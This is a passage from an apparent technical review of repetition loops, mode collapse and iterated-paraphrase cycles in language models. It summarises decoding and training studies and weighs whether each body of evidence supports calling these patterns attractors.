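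Small reasoning models still had the problem in 2026. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B reasoning without end on a noticeable share of prompts, so the developers imposed a limit of 32,000 tokens. They suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, since larger models in the same families stop much more reliably. The two Phi-4 models allow a partial check of this explanation. The "plus" version had some additional reinforcement learning but looped about as often as the other.

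A loop often begins before any wording repeats. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal activity and found that the model typically cycled through the same few groups, in different words, before it began to repeat itself exactly. Phrases such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually common just before the repetition started, as the model kept retrying a step it could not complete.

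### Does a higher temperature remove the cause?

Pipis and colleagues found that raising the temperature reduced looping in all the reasoning models they tested, but that the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. To find out why, they trained a small model, with about 85 million parameters, on a path-finding task. A path runs from a start to a junction with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. At each point, the training examples take the correct next step with probability 0.7 and go back to the start with probability 0.3.

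Learning to go back is easier than learning which branch is correct. A model that cannot tell the five branches apart splits the 0.7 probability evenly among them, giving each 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding always picks it. The trained model got stuck this way. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random.

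In a version where the training examples sometimes explored wrong branches, raising the temperature to 1 increased accuracy to 72%. The randomness let the model escape the loop but didn't teach it which branch was right, so its responses averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

The result was different when the errors were small. In another version, the training examples showed random choices of branch, with a return to the start after each wrong one. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the branches, but its slight preferences persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept returning to the same branches and reached the goal in 44% of cases. Accuracy was about 99% at the higher temperatures, and at a temperature of 1 the responses were as short as they should be. Raising the temperature therefore remedies small errors but mostly hides the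 problem when errors are large.

One real loop showed signs of a large error by the student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B. Pipis and colleagues cut off one of its solutions where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations at a temperature of 0.7. Only one contained an insight that would advance the solution, compared with 34 of 50 when the teacher model continued the same text. At a temperature of 1, the counts were 8 for the student and 32 for the teacher.

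The same path-finding task shows that the feedback could come from repetitive training examples. When just one training example in a thousand did nothing but loop, the model's probability of going back rose toward 1 as a loop continued, whereas it stayed roughly constant without those examples. This supports Li and colleagues' emphasis on the training data.

Raising the temperature helps only up to a point. On 18 school mathematics problems, Farid found that Qwen3-0.6B reached an answer within 1,024 tokens in 28% of cases at a temperature of 0.2, 61% at 0.6 and 22% at 1.0. In the failures at 0.2, the model returned to the same step in slightly different words until it ran out of tokens, so a detector that looks for exact repetition would have missed all of them. On LoopBench, numerical loops persisted even at a temperature of 1.

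### Penalties and retraining

Developers can also penalize repetition directly when the program picks a token. The standard repetition penalty divides the positive scores of all tokens already in the text by a constant, such as 1.15. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports that penalties of at least 1.15 reduce repetition in several cases but can make unrelated output worse, depending on the model and the task. The risk is greater in code, which has to reuse names and symbols. A presence penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared. Chen and Wang still found positions with no exit at presence penalties of 1 and 2, as one would expect if the repeated token's score leads the others by more than the penalty.

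The DRY penalty, short for "don't repeat yourself", is more selective. It applies only to a token that would extend a repetition of earlier text, and it grows with the length of the repetition.

Changing the rule for discarding unlikely tokens does little to improve long texts at ordinary temperatures. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens by disabling the token that ends a response. At a temperature of 1, a judging model rated the openings at about 5 out of 10 and the endings at about 2.5, whichever rule they used. These ratings cover overall quality, so they don't show how much of the decline came from loops.

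Other remedies change the training. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificial texts that repeat one sentence until the context window is full. They trained it to give each token half the probability it had in the previous copy, so a token with a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next. With this method, called DITTO, probabilities fell as copies accumulated instead of rising. With greedy decoding, the share of repeated four-word sequences dropped from 44.2% to 22.0% and the share of repeated sentences from 14.5% to 2.9%. Human judges preferred the fine-tuned model's texts to the original model's in 84% of comparisons.

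Unlikelihood training, an earlier method that lowers the probability of tokens already in the text, cut repeated four-word sequences further, to 7.6%. But its continuations often had little to do with the opening, and judges preferred DITTO in 65% of comparisons. Neither method makes much difference when the program samples tokens. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the untreated model repeated only 1.4% of four-word sequences, close to the human rate of 1.1%.

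Training examples can also teach a model to try new options. In the path-finding task with small errors, Pipis and colleagues changed the examples so that each return to the junction slightly favored unvisited branches. Greedy decoding then never visited a branch twice, and accuracy rose from 44% to 100%. This addresses the cause more directly than a penalty does, but nobody yet knows how well it would work on the much messier reasoning of a full-sized model.

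### Do disturbed loops come back?

Repetition loops usually last until the output ends under greedy decoding, and they behave like metastable states under sampling. In one of Farid's GPT-2 runs at a temperature of 0.55, the text entered two loops and left each one after more than a hundred tokens. Different prompts lead to different loops, and the repeated sentence comes from the text itself. Xu and colleagues' results with random strings suggest that almost any sentence can become a loop once it has been copied often enough.

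There is much less evidence on whether models return to a loop after leaving it. Farid, like Chen and Wang, counts a run as having left as soon as it produces one token that doesn't belong to the loop, even if it resumes the same sentence a few words later. Their figures therefore show how rarely an exact loop breaks, but not what happens afterward. The copying mechanism gives a reason to expect a return, because all the old copies remain in the context after a different sentence appears, and a few matching words could restart the loop.

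Two of Farid's attempts to break loops come closer to a test. In the first, GPT-2 ran at a temperature of 0.3, and the program raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop. The share of outputs ending in a loop fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% of outputs were still more repetitive than nearly all human text. That score covers the whole output, including the loop that triggered the change, so it exaggerates the failure. In the second, at a temperature of 0.5, the program deleted the loop from its first token onward and sampled again. No exact loops remained, but 91% of outputs were still repetitive. Farid concludes that the context keeps the model stuck, so changing the temperature can't fix the problem. But GPT-2's text is mostly repetitive at such low temperatures, so the second result could reflect the model's usual output rather than a pull back toward the deleted loop.

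Restarting a model from the start of a loop doesn't test whether it would return to the loop after a disturbance either, because the text is unchanged. When Pipis and colleagues restarted OpenThinker3-1.5B with greedy decoding from the point where its final loop began, all five continuations looped again. None of the teacher model's five continuations from the same text did, which shows that the text alone doesn't keep a run in a loop.

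## Is mode collapse an attractor?

In mode collapse, a model keeps giving a few similar answers to an open-ended request. The name comes from statistics, where the mode of a distribution is its most probable value. Detecting mode collapse requires sending the same request many times and comparing the results, whereas a repetition loop is visible in a single text.

A low temperature also makes answers similar, but the user can undo that by raising the temperature. A model with mode collapse gives similar answers even at a temperature of 1, because it puts most of the probability on a few answers. Model collapse is a different problem, in which variety is lost over generations of models trained on earlier models' output.

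Some researchers have called the favored answers attractors. Their experiments show that the distributions are narrow, but not yet that anything pulls a text toward those answers.

### Where the idea came from

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, is an early description of mode collapse that uses the vocabulary of attractors. It showed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was far more confident in its answers than the base model, davinci. Dissimilar prompts led text-davinci-002 to different standard answers, as if each answer had its own basin of attraction. Another model, tuned to write positive text, drifted toward wedding parties from almost any opening.

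The post's original title attributed mode collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the language model toward answers that score well. But janus later added a correction, after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples. The follow-up found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in a model trained with RLHF, and some cases in which RLHF models were less certain than base models.

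Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B at a temperature of 1. When asked to invent 100 customers, the chat model used only three nationalities, six of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and ages from 28 to 35. The base model used all 16 types and ages from under 10 to nearly 70. Mohammadi also had each model continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The base model's continuations were scattered, while the chat model's formed four clusters. The average similarity between pairs of continuations, measured by shared vocabulary on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model.

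Mohammadi calls the four clusters attractor states because the chat model seemed to return to them. He took one of its descriptions of Hopper, changed "She was" to "She was not" at the start of the second sentence, and let the model continue. The first new tokens had low probabilities, but then the probabilities rose and the text returned to one of the usual descriptions.

This is the right kind of experiment, but the only evidence for the claim is a single edit shown in one figure. Mohammadi doesn't report the number of runs, how often the model returned after the edit, or any result for the same edit in the base model. The edited text still began with Hopper's date and place of birth, so a model without any attractor would probably also continue with her biography.

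Attraction may have little to do with how the clusters form. Mohammadi prints a typical text for each, and they begin "born on November 9", "an American computer scientist", "a pioneering computer scientist" and "a computer scientist who helped". The first few words of a run may therefore determine its cluster, with the rest of the text following from them. In that case, runs from one starting point would be spreading out to four clusters, whereas an attractor brings runs from many starting points together.

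### How similar are the answers?

Earlier comparisons found that post-training reduces variety. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). West and Potts found in 2025 that base models' outputs were more varied than those of aligned models, which post-training has adapted to human preferences.

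*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of similarity and covers more than 70 models. It used 100 open-ended requests that real users had sent to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from every model, at a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average embedding similarity between two answers was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to randomly chosen requests.

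Different models also gave similar answers to the same request, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have been trained on other models' output, but developers publish too little about their data for anyone to check.

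These similarity scores need a better baseline, because two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so their embeddings are close even if the ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* by pairing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline explains only part of the effect. People might also write mostly about rivers when asked for a metaphor for time, but nobody collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unknown how much of the effect is specific to language models.

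That metaphor is the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and had another model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of answers, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6% (some answers offered several metaphors). Jiang and colleagues also shared their answers from 43 models, of which 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% weaving. So the answers are at least as concentrated as Jiang and colleagues thought, but they have one favorite and many rare alternatives instead of two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

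### Which stage of training removes the variety?

Karouzos and colleagues could track the loss of diversity through training because the developers of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, released a copy after every stage. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through the usual three stages of post-training with different data: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

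| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Think learned from the reasoning of only two teacher models, and nearly all of its loss of variety came in the first stage. Instruct learned from a broader mix of sources and lost more during DPO. Its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost. These differences may explain why studies of other models disagree. For example, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO removed it.

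The same paper notes that several models often write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse, and cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced this habit in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Models don't share every habit, however. The names they use most often differ, with "Elara" typical of Google's Gemma.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement with only correct answers, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so nearly all the variety lost there had come from wrong programs. On mathematics problems, 57–64% of the narrowing remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained.

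The trade-off is harder to judge for stories, which have no correct answer. The diversity of Think's stories fell by 63%, although a judging model preferred them to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Their vocabulary became more varied, so counting distinct words would not have revealed the collapse.

### What reinforcement learning aims for

The usual objective in reinforcement learning has two parts. The model should earn a high average reward, and its probabilities should stay close to those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far they have moved, and a constant *β* sets the penalty for moving. If *π*ref(*y*) is the reference model's probability of answer *y* and *R*(*y*) is its reward, the best possible model gives each answer a probability

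*π*\*(*y*) proportional to *π*ref(*y*) · exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this known result to show that the objective itself often favors a single kind of answer.

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, but one earns 0.1 more reward. With *β* at 0.1, that answer becomes exp(1), or about 2.7, times as likely as the other. With *β* at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, it becomes exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely. The model would then practically never give the other answer, even if the difference in reward was only noise.

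If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor multiplies both of their probabilities equally, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 9% of the time and by a rare method 1% of the time, and is wrong the other 90%. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, ideal training with a small *β* removes the wrong answers and leaves the two methods at about 90% and 10%, and making *β* even smaller doesn't change that 9-to-1 ratio.

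GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small correction to the reward. A good but rare answer receives a bonus of *β* times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than a common good answer. In the example, the bonus is *β* · ln 9, which makes the two methods equally likely. In their experiments, the correction improved both diversity and quality.

A weaker KL penalty makes the collapse worse, although the paper's title suggests that the penalty causes it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward and treats the penalty as a counterweight.

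The Olmo results don't fit a simple version of this theory. When the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without the two earlier stages or a KL penalty, the resulting models kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity. This may be because the formula describes a model after perfect training, and real training stops well before that point. These models were also much less accurate, solving 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

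### Why familiar answers win

In creative tasks many answers are equally good, so under the formula their probability ratios should stay the same as in the base model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that these ratios change because people prefer familiar text, which makes the reward favor typical answers over equally good ones. They call this typicality bias.

To test for it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt from HelpSteer, a public dataset. Human raters had judged the two answers in each pair equally correct, but they still tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The weight of this preference, *α*, was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

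The effect on training follows from the formula above. Suppose the reward is the true quality plus *α* times the logarithm of the base model's probability. Dividing the second term by *β* and taking the exponential turns it into *π*ref(*y*) raised to the power *α*/*β*. Together with the *π*ref(*y*) already in the formula, this gives, for answers of equal quality,

*π*\*(*y*) proportional to *π*ref(*y*)^*γ*, where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

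Any positive *α* makes the power *γ* greater than one, which favors answers that were already common. If *α* is four times *β*, *γ* is 5. If the base model tells two jokes 60% and 40% of the time, the tuned model then tells them about 88% and 12% of the time, because 0.6⁵ is 0.0778 and 0.4⁵ is 0.0102. The estimates of *α* can't be put directly into this formula, because they use probabilities per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. They are therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of how large *γ* is in practice.

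The formula resembles a temperature of 1/*γ*, but it applies to whole answers rather than individual tokens. Suppose a base model tells one joke half the time and spreads the other half over ten equally likely jokes that all begin with the same different word. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.2 changes nothing, because the two opening words are equally likely and so are the ten continuations. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fifth power and renormalizing increases the single joke's probability to 99.99%. For the same reason, raising the sampling temperature doesn't simply reverse mode collapse.

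### How much variety can a prompt restore?

Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which discards more of the unlikely tokens when the most likely token has a high probability. Fewer pairs of answers were almost identical, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Changing the request works better. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers and their probabilities, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". Zhang and colleagues reason that the most typical response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set. The table gives average diversity scores from *Verbalized Sampling*. A score of 0 means all answers have the same embedding.

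| What the user asks for | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers in a list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for probabilities raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and, in one comparison, recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Human raters' diversity scores, on a scale from 1 to 4, also rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems.

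Most of the improvement comes from asking for a list, which alone accounts for 66% of the gain for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers at once, or slightly worse. In a list, the model can read its earlier answers and avoid them, which it can't do when each answer comes from a separate request.

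Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights and that changes at inference time alone can't fix it. But the only such change they tested was suppressing the model's reasoning before it answered. The results with lists show that many of the missing answers are still available, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased variety. The weights determine a model's default answers, but a different prompt can still elicit many of the others.

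### A narrow distribution has no trajectory

Fifty independent answers to one prompt are fifty separate runs from the same starting point. No answer becomes the input for another, so there is no sequence that could approach a state, stay near it or return to it. Similarly, getting forty red balls in fifty draws from an urn is evidence about what the urn contains, not of movement toward red. Repeated sampling from the same prompt is therefore the no-feedback null model, and a loop has to show more convergence than this to be evidence of an attractor.

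Similar answers to different prompts come closer to meeting the definition, because they show runs from different starts ending in the same place. Examples include the wedding parties and the reduced variety across prompts that Kirk and colleagues found. But a fixed bias could also produce similar answers. A model biased toward the name Elias will use it in stories about sailors and in stories about bakers, regardless of the preceding text. Similarity between models is even weaker evidence, because no run passes from one model to another.

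A defender of the term can reply that a single answer does have a trajectory, because each token changes the text that the model reads next, and that different openings might lead to the same continuation. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, measured such trajectories. They represented each step by the log-probabilities that the model gave to all possible next tokens, and estimated how many dimensions the resulting path filled. The method counts the pairs of points within a distance *ε* of each other. This count grows in proportion to *ε* if the points lie along a line, and to *ε*² if they fill a surface.

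The dimension dropped sharply when a text began to loop. Du and Tanaka-Ishii raised the share of runs without collapse from 8% to 56% at a temperature of 0.7 by damping the most persistent patterns in the internal data the model carries from one token to the next. This supports the view that a run can become trapped while the model is writing. However, by "mode collapse" they mean looping and loss of variety within a single text, and a run can become confined without ending up where other runs do. They avoid the strict term "attractor" because they consider attractors in language models "neither well-defined nor directly observable" in general, and instead measure how much of the space a run can still reach.

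The metaphors about time suggest a more direct test. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 85% of the answers that committed to one metaphor chose a river. An experimenter could begin the model's answer with "Time is a glacier" and let the model finish it. If the text turns to rivers within a few sentences, and does the same after openings about trains, candles and pickpockets, the river is acting as an attractor. If the model keeps writing about the glacier, it only had a strong preference for how to begin. The experimenter would also need to test the base model with the same openings, because glaciers lead to rivers in ordinary prose too. Only a more frequent return to rivers in the tuned model would show that post-training had created the tendency.

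## What happens when a model keeps rewriting its own text?

When a model paraphrases a text and then keeps paraphrasing its own output, the wording often starts to alternate between two similar versions while the meaning stays roughly the same. The sequence can look like a cycle or a fixed point depending on whether researchers compare wording or meaning, which explains why two of the main studies seem to disagree. Wang and colleagues compared wordings and found cycles, while Tacheny compared meanings and found that the text settled in one region.

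### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 English sentences and 300 paragraphs written by people. In the main experiment, eight models paraphrased the sentences for 15 rounds in a replace loop. In each round, the program generated ten candidates at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9 and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

One of their examples starts from a paragraph that praises Australia. The table shows how three of its phrases changed.

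| Round | Wages | Shops | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "fair compensation" | "lively shopping areas" | "stunning" |
| 4 | "fair pay" | "vibrant shopping districts" | "breathtaking" |
| 5 | "fair compensation" | "lively shopping areas" | "stunning" |
| 6 | "fair pay" | "vibrant shopping districts" | "breathtaking" |
| 7 | "fair compensation" | "lively shopping areas" | "stunning" |

The paragraph as a whole never repeats exactly. For instance, the "beautiful beaches" of round 5 are "picturesque beaches" in round 7.

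To measure this pattern, Wang and colleagues compare each text with the one two rounds earlier. If *T*ᵢ is the text after round *i*, *d* is the edit distance on a scale from 0 to 1, and *M* is the number of rounds, the 2-periodicity score is

*τ* = 1 − [*d*(*T*₃, *T*₁) + *d*(*T*₄, *T*₂) + … + *d*(*T*ₘ, *T*ₘ₋₂)] / (*M* − 2), with *m* = *M*

With 15 rounds, the score is one minus the average of 13 distances, so an exact alternation between two texts scores 1. On the English sentences, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, Mistral-7B 0.71, Llama-3-8B 0.72, GPT-4o 0.81, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

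The models also became more certain of what to write. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about a text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it has to choose from at each step. The perplexity of each paraphrase, given the text before it, soon fell to a low level. Wang and colleagues also computed the perplexity of the earlier text given the later one. This started high, since a model can hardly guess a person's original wording from a paraphrase, but it fell until it matched the perplexity of the paraphrase given the earlier text. By then, each of two successive texts was a likely paraphrase of the other, which is what a two-step cycle requires.

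### What a high score means

A high score doesn't prove that a loop alternates. The table gives the scores of four invented loops.

| Invented loop | Distance from the previous round | Distance from two rounds earlier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text every time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact alternation between two wordings | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Steady drift, in which a different tenth of the text changes each round | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
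| A fresh paraphrase each round, with no return to earlier wordings | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The 0.68 in the last row is the distance Wang and colleagues report for a direct paraphrase, so all the models scored well above what unrelated paraphrases would give. To tell alternation from drift or a fixed text, we also need the distances between neighbouring rounds. Wang and colleagues plotted the distances between all pairs of rounds, and the plots show a checkerboard pattern, which is good evidence of alternation. Even-numbered rounds resemble one another, as do odd-numbered rounds, and neighbouring rounds differ more.

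A score of 0.86 means that texts two rounds apart still differed by 0.14 on average, and Llama-3-70B's score of 0.60 means they differed by 0.40, so these scores are not evidence that the text returned exactly to an earlier version. Part of the difference comes from the early rounds, which the average includes.

Geng and colleagues instead counted exact repeats, in loops that also used sampling but generated only one candidate per round. Over 50 rounds, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences, depending on where the opening sentences came from, whereas an exact two-step cycle would contain only two. Over 500 rounds, the average rose to between 104 and 163. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred, but short sentences inside them did, such as "Suddenly, the ghost appears", which came up 41 times in a 50-round run.

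Different models can also behave very differently from the same starting text. Starting from "We begin with a prologue" at a temperature of 0.7, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between the same two sentences as it had under greedy decoding, and was still doing so after 50 rounds. Llama-3.1-8B turned the same five words into a 36-word sentence about background information and a solid foundation. This fits the Llama models' lower scores in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

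The selection rule in that experiment probably made the cycles more regular. If the most likely paraphrase has a 30% chance of coming up in a single draw, it has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of appearing at least once in ten independent draws, and the program keeps it whenever it appears. The chance of following the most likely path for two rounds in a row therefore rises from 9% to 94%. This is close to greedy decoding, under which every loop with a limited text length must end in a cycle.

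Wang and colleagues' comparison supports this. The score fell when the program picked a candidate at random. It also fell when the program picked the least likely candidate, but the meaning changed more. The alternation therefore comes partly from the selection rule, though it also occurred without one in Qwen2.5-7B's prologue sentences.

### Why two versions?

A paraphrase has to differ from its input, so the instruction to paraphrase rules out a fixed point. Suppose a model strongly favors two wordings of a sentence, A and B. Given A, it has to write something else, and B is the best remaining option. Given B, it returns to A for the same reason.

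If this is the reason, a model that has to avoid two earlier texts should rotate among three. Wang and colleagues tested this by including both the previous and current versions in the prompt, and the loop switched to a period of three. This result is the best evidence about the mechanism, because the explanation predicts that specific change. It also suggests that the number of versions in the cycle depends on the instruction, while the model's preferences determine which versions appear.

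Wang and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that cycles arise in any task where the model can reconstruct the previous text from the current one. They tested four more tasks on the paragraphs, with these scores:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing, for comparison | 0.80 |
| Simplifying | 0.83 |
| Polishing | 0.86 |
| Switching between formal and informal style | 0.65 |
| Translating between English and Chinese | 0.87 |

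For translation and style, the experimenters alternated between two instructions, so the test itself created the period of two. Every second text is in English whatever the model does. A high score therefore shows that a round trip changes the text little, which is a fixed point if each round trip counts as one step. Geng and colleagues saw something similar with English and French. GPT-4o-mini's translations of a sentence about Mr. Darcy's letter had "a mix of emotions" for ten rounds, then "a mixture of emotions", and later "a mix" again.

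Polishing and simplifying use the same instruction every time, but neither is obviously reversible, since polishing a text again doesn't restore the rough draft. These loops could also score well because the text changes little from one round to the next.

For paraphrasing, the alternation survived several attempts to break it up:

- **Prompts:** choosing at random among four wordings of the instruction in each round left the checkerboard in place. A more demanding prompt, which asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67.
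- **Models:** the pattern persisted when GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B took turns. Llama-3-8B also found the other models' paraphrases increasingly predictable as the rounds went on, so the models seem to favor similar wordings.
- **Temperature:** with GPT-4o-mini, distances grew as the temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.5, but the alternation was still visible. Higher temperatures produced nonsense.

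The temperature result is less surprising if the program still kept the likeliest of ten candidates, because that rule removes some of the added randomness.

### One loop that settles and one that wanders

Tacheny studied rewriting through embeddings, with a similarity score adjusted to match human judgments. In his definition, a cluster is a stretch of consecutive steps in which each text has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before it, and all texts lie within a chosen radius of the cluster's center. The rule tolerates up to two exceptions in a row. That center is what he calls the attractor. He then distinguishes three regimes:

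- **Contractive:** from some step onward, the loop stays in a single cluster.
- **Oscillatory:** the loop moves back and forth among a limited number of clusters.
- **Exploratory:** the loop keeps moving and no stable cluster forms.

Both of his loops began with "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations" and ran for 50 steps on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, at a temperature of 0.8. In one loop, he asked the model to make the sentence slightly more natural without changing its meaning. In the other, he asked it to summarize the text and then negate the main idea in an abstract way.

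The paraphrasing loop was contractive. Similarity between successive sentences ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the opening sentence leveled off near 0.75. In the negation loop, similarity between successive sentences mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, similarity to the opening sentence stayed mostly below 0.2, and no cluster formed. Tacheny concludes that the prompt controls the regime. He did not observe the oscillatory regime.

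The two prompts clearly produced different behavior, but the case for an attractor in the first loop is weak. Any stretch of text that meets the thresholds has an attractor by definition, because its center counts as one. The number of attractors depends on the radius. The same run had five at a radius of 0.1, two at 0.2 and one at 0.3. At the smallest radius, the loop passed through its five clusters one after another, which slow drift would also produce. The clusters did not steadily tighten either, since the last two were looser than the first three. The loop was run only once, from one sentence, so it is unknown whether other starting sentences would lead to the same place.

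### The same run can cycle and stand still

Tacheny published every sentence from both loops, so we can analyze them with other measures. From step 3 to step 13 of the paraphrasing loop, music bridges "cultural divides" in the odd-numbered sentences and transcends "cultural boundaries" in the even-numbered ones. This is the alternation that Wang and colleagues describe, and at the medium radius all of these sentences fall in one of Tacheny's clusters.

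The negation loop also looks different depending on what is measured. From step 20 to the end, the position flips with each new sentence, 30 times in a row. Every even-numbered sentence presents reality or truth as subjective, fluid or chaotic, and every odd-numbered one presents it as fixed, objective or ordered.

| Part of the run | Observable | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing, steps 3–13 | Choice of phrase | Alternates between two |
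| Paraphrasing, steps 3–13 | Embedding | Stays in one region |
| Negation, steps 20–50 | Embedding | Forms no cluster |
| Negation, steps 20–50 | Position taken | Alternates between two |
| Negation, steps 20–50 | Topic | Stays on the nature of reality |

Tacheny mentions the movement between opposing positions when he introduces the transcript, but still classifies the loop as exploratory. His procedure could hardly have classified it differently, because a cluster needs consecutive texts that resemble each other. Even a perfect alternation between two dissimilar sentences would produce no clusters. The procedure can detect an oscillation only if the text stays in each region for several steps. Comparing each sentence with the one two steps earlier, as Wang and colleagues do, would be a better test.

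The flipping is expected, because the prompt requires a negation at every step. The change of topic is more interesting. The loop left music within three steps and never returned to it, moving instead to reality and consciousness, which the prompt doesn't mention. The request for an abstract negation may have encouraged this.

These disagreements arise because an observable computed from a single text can miss a cycle but can't create one. If a loop alternates between exactly the same two texts, the observable either alternates too or stays constant. It stays constant when both texts have the same value, as two paraphrases do if the observable is their meaning. An alternating observable therefore shows that the text is changing, but a constant one is compatible with a fixed text, a cycle or endless new wordings.

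In practice, two paraphrases match only approximately. Wang and colleagues found that similarity in meaning to the original also alternated slightly for most models. Meaning can also drift. By step 50, Tacheny's text described music as connecting people across "time zones" instead of generations. Wording is therefore the relevant measure for a researcher who wants varied paraphrases for training data, while studying what survives a long chain of retellings requires measuring content.

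### When the text is a program

Some of these measurements are easier on computer programs, because a researcher can separate a program's structure from its names and comments. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 improve the readability of 230 Java files five times in a row, at a temperature of 0. The share of unchanged lines rose from 45% in the first round to 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% in the next four, so the changes became small but did not stop.

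They also started from two altered copies of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. Peitek and colleagues conclude that the versions converge, but their similarity scores support a weaker claim. Similarity between the original files and the copies without comments fell from 0.98 to about 0.87. The copies with meaningless names became only slightly more similar to the other two versions, rising from 0.85 to about 0.87. All three pairs ended up about equally similar, whereas a shared attractor would make the versions more and more alike.

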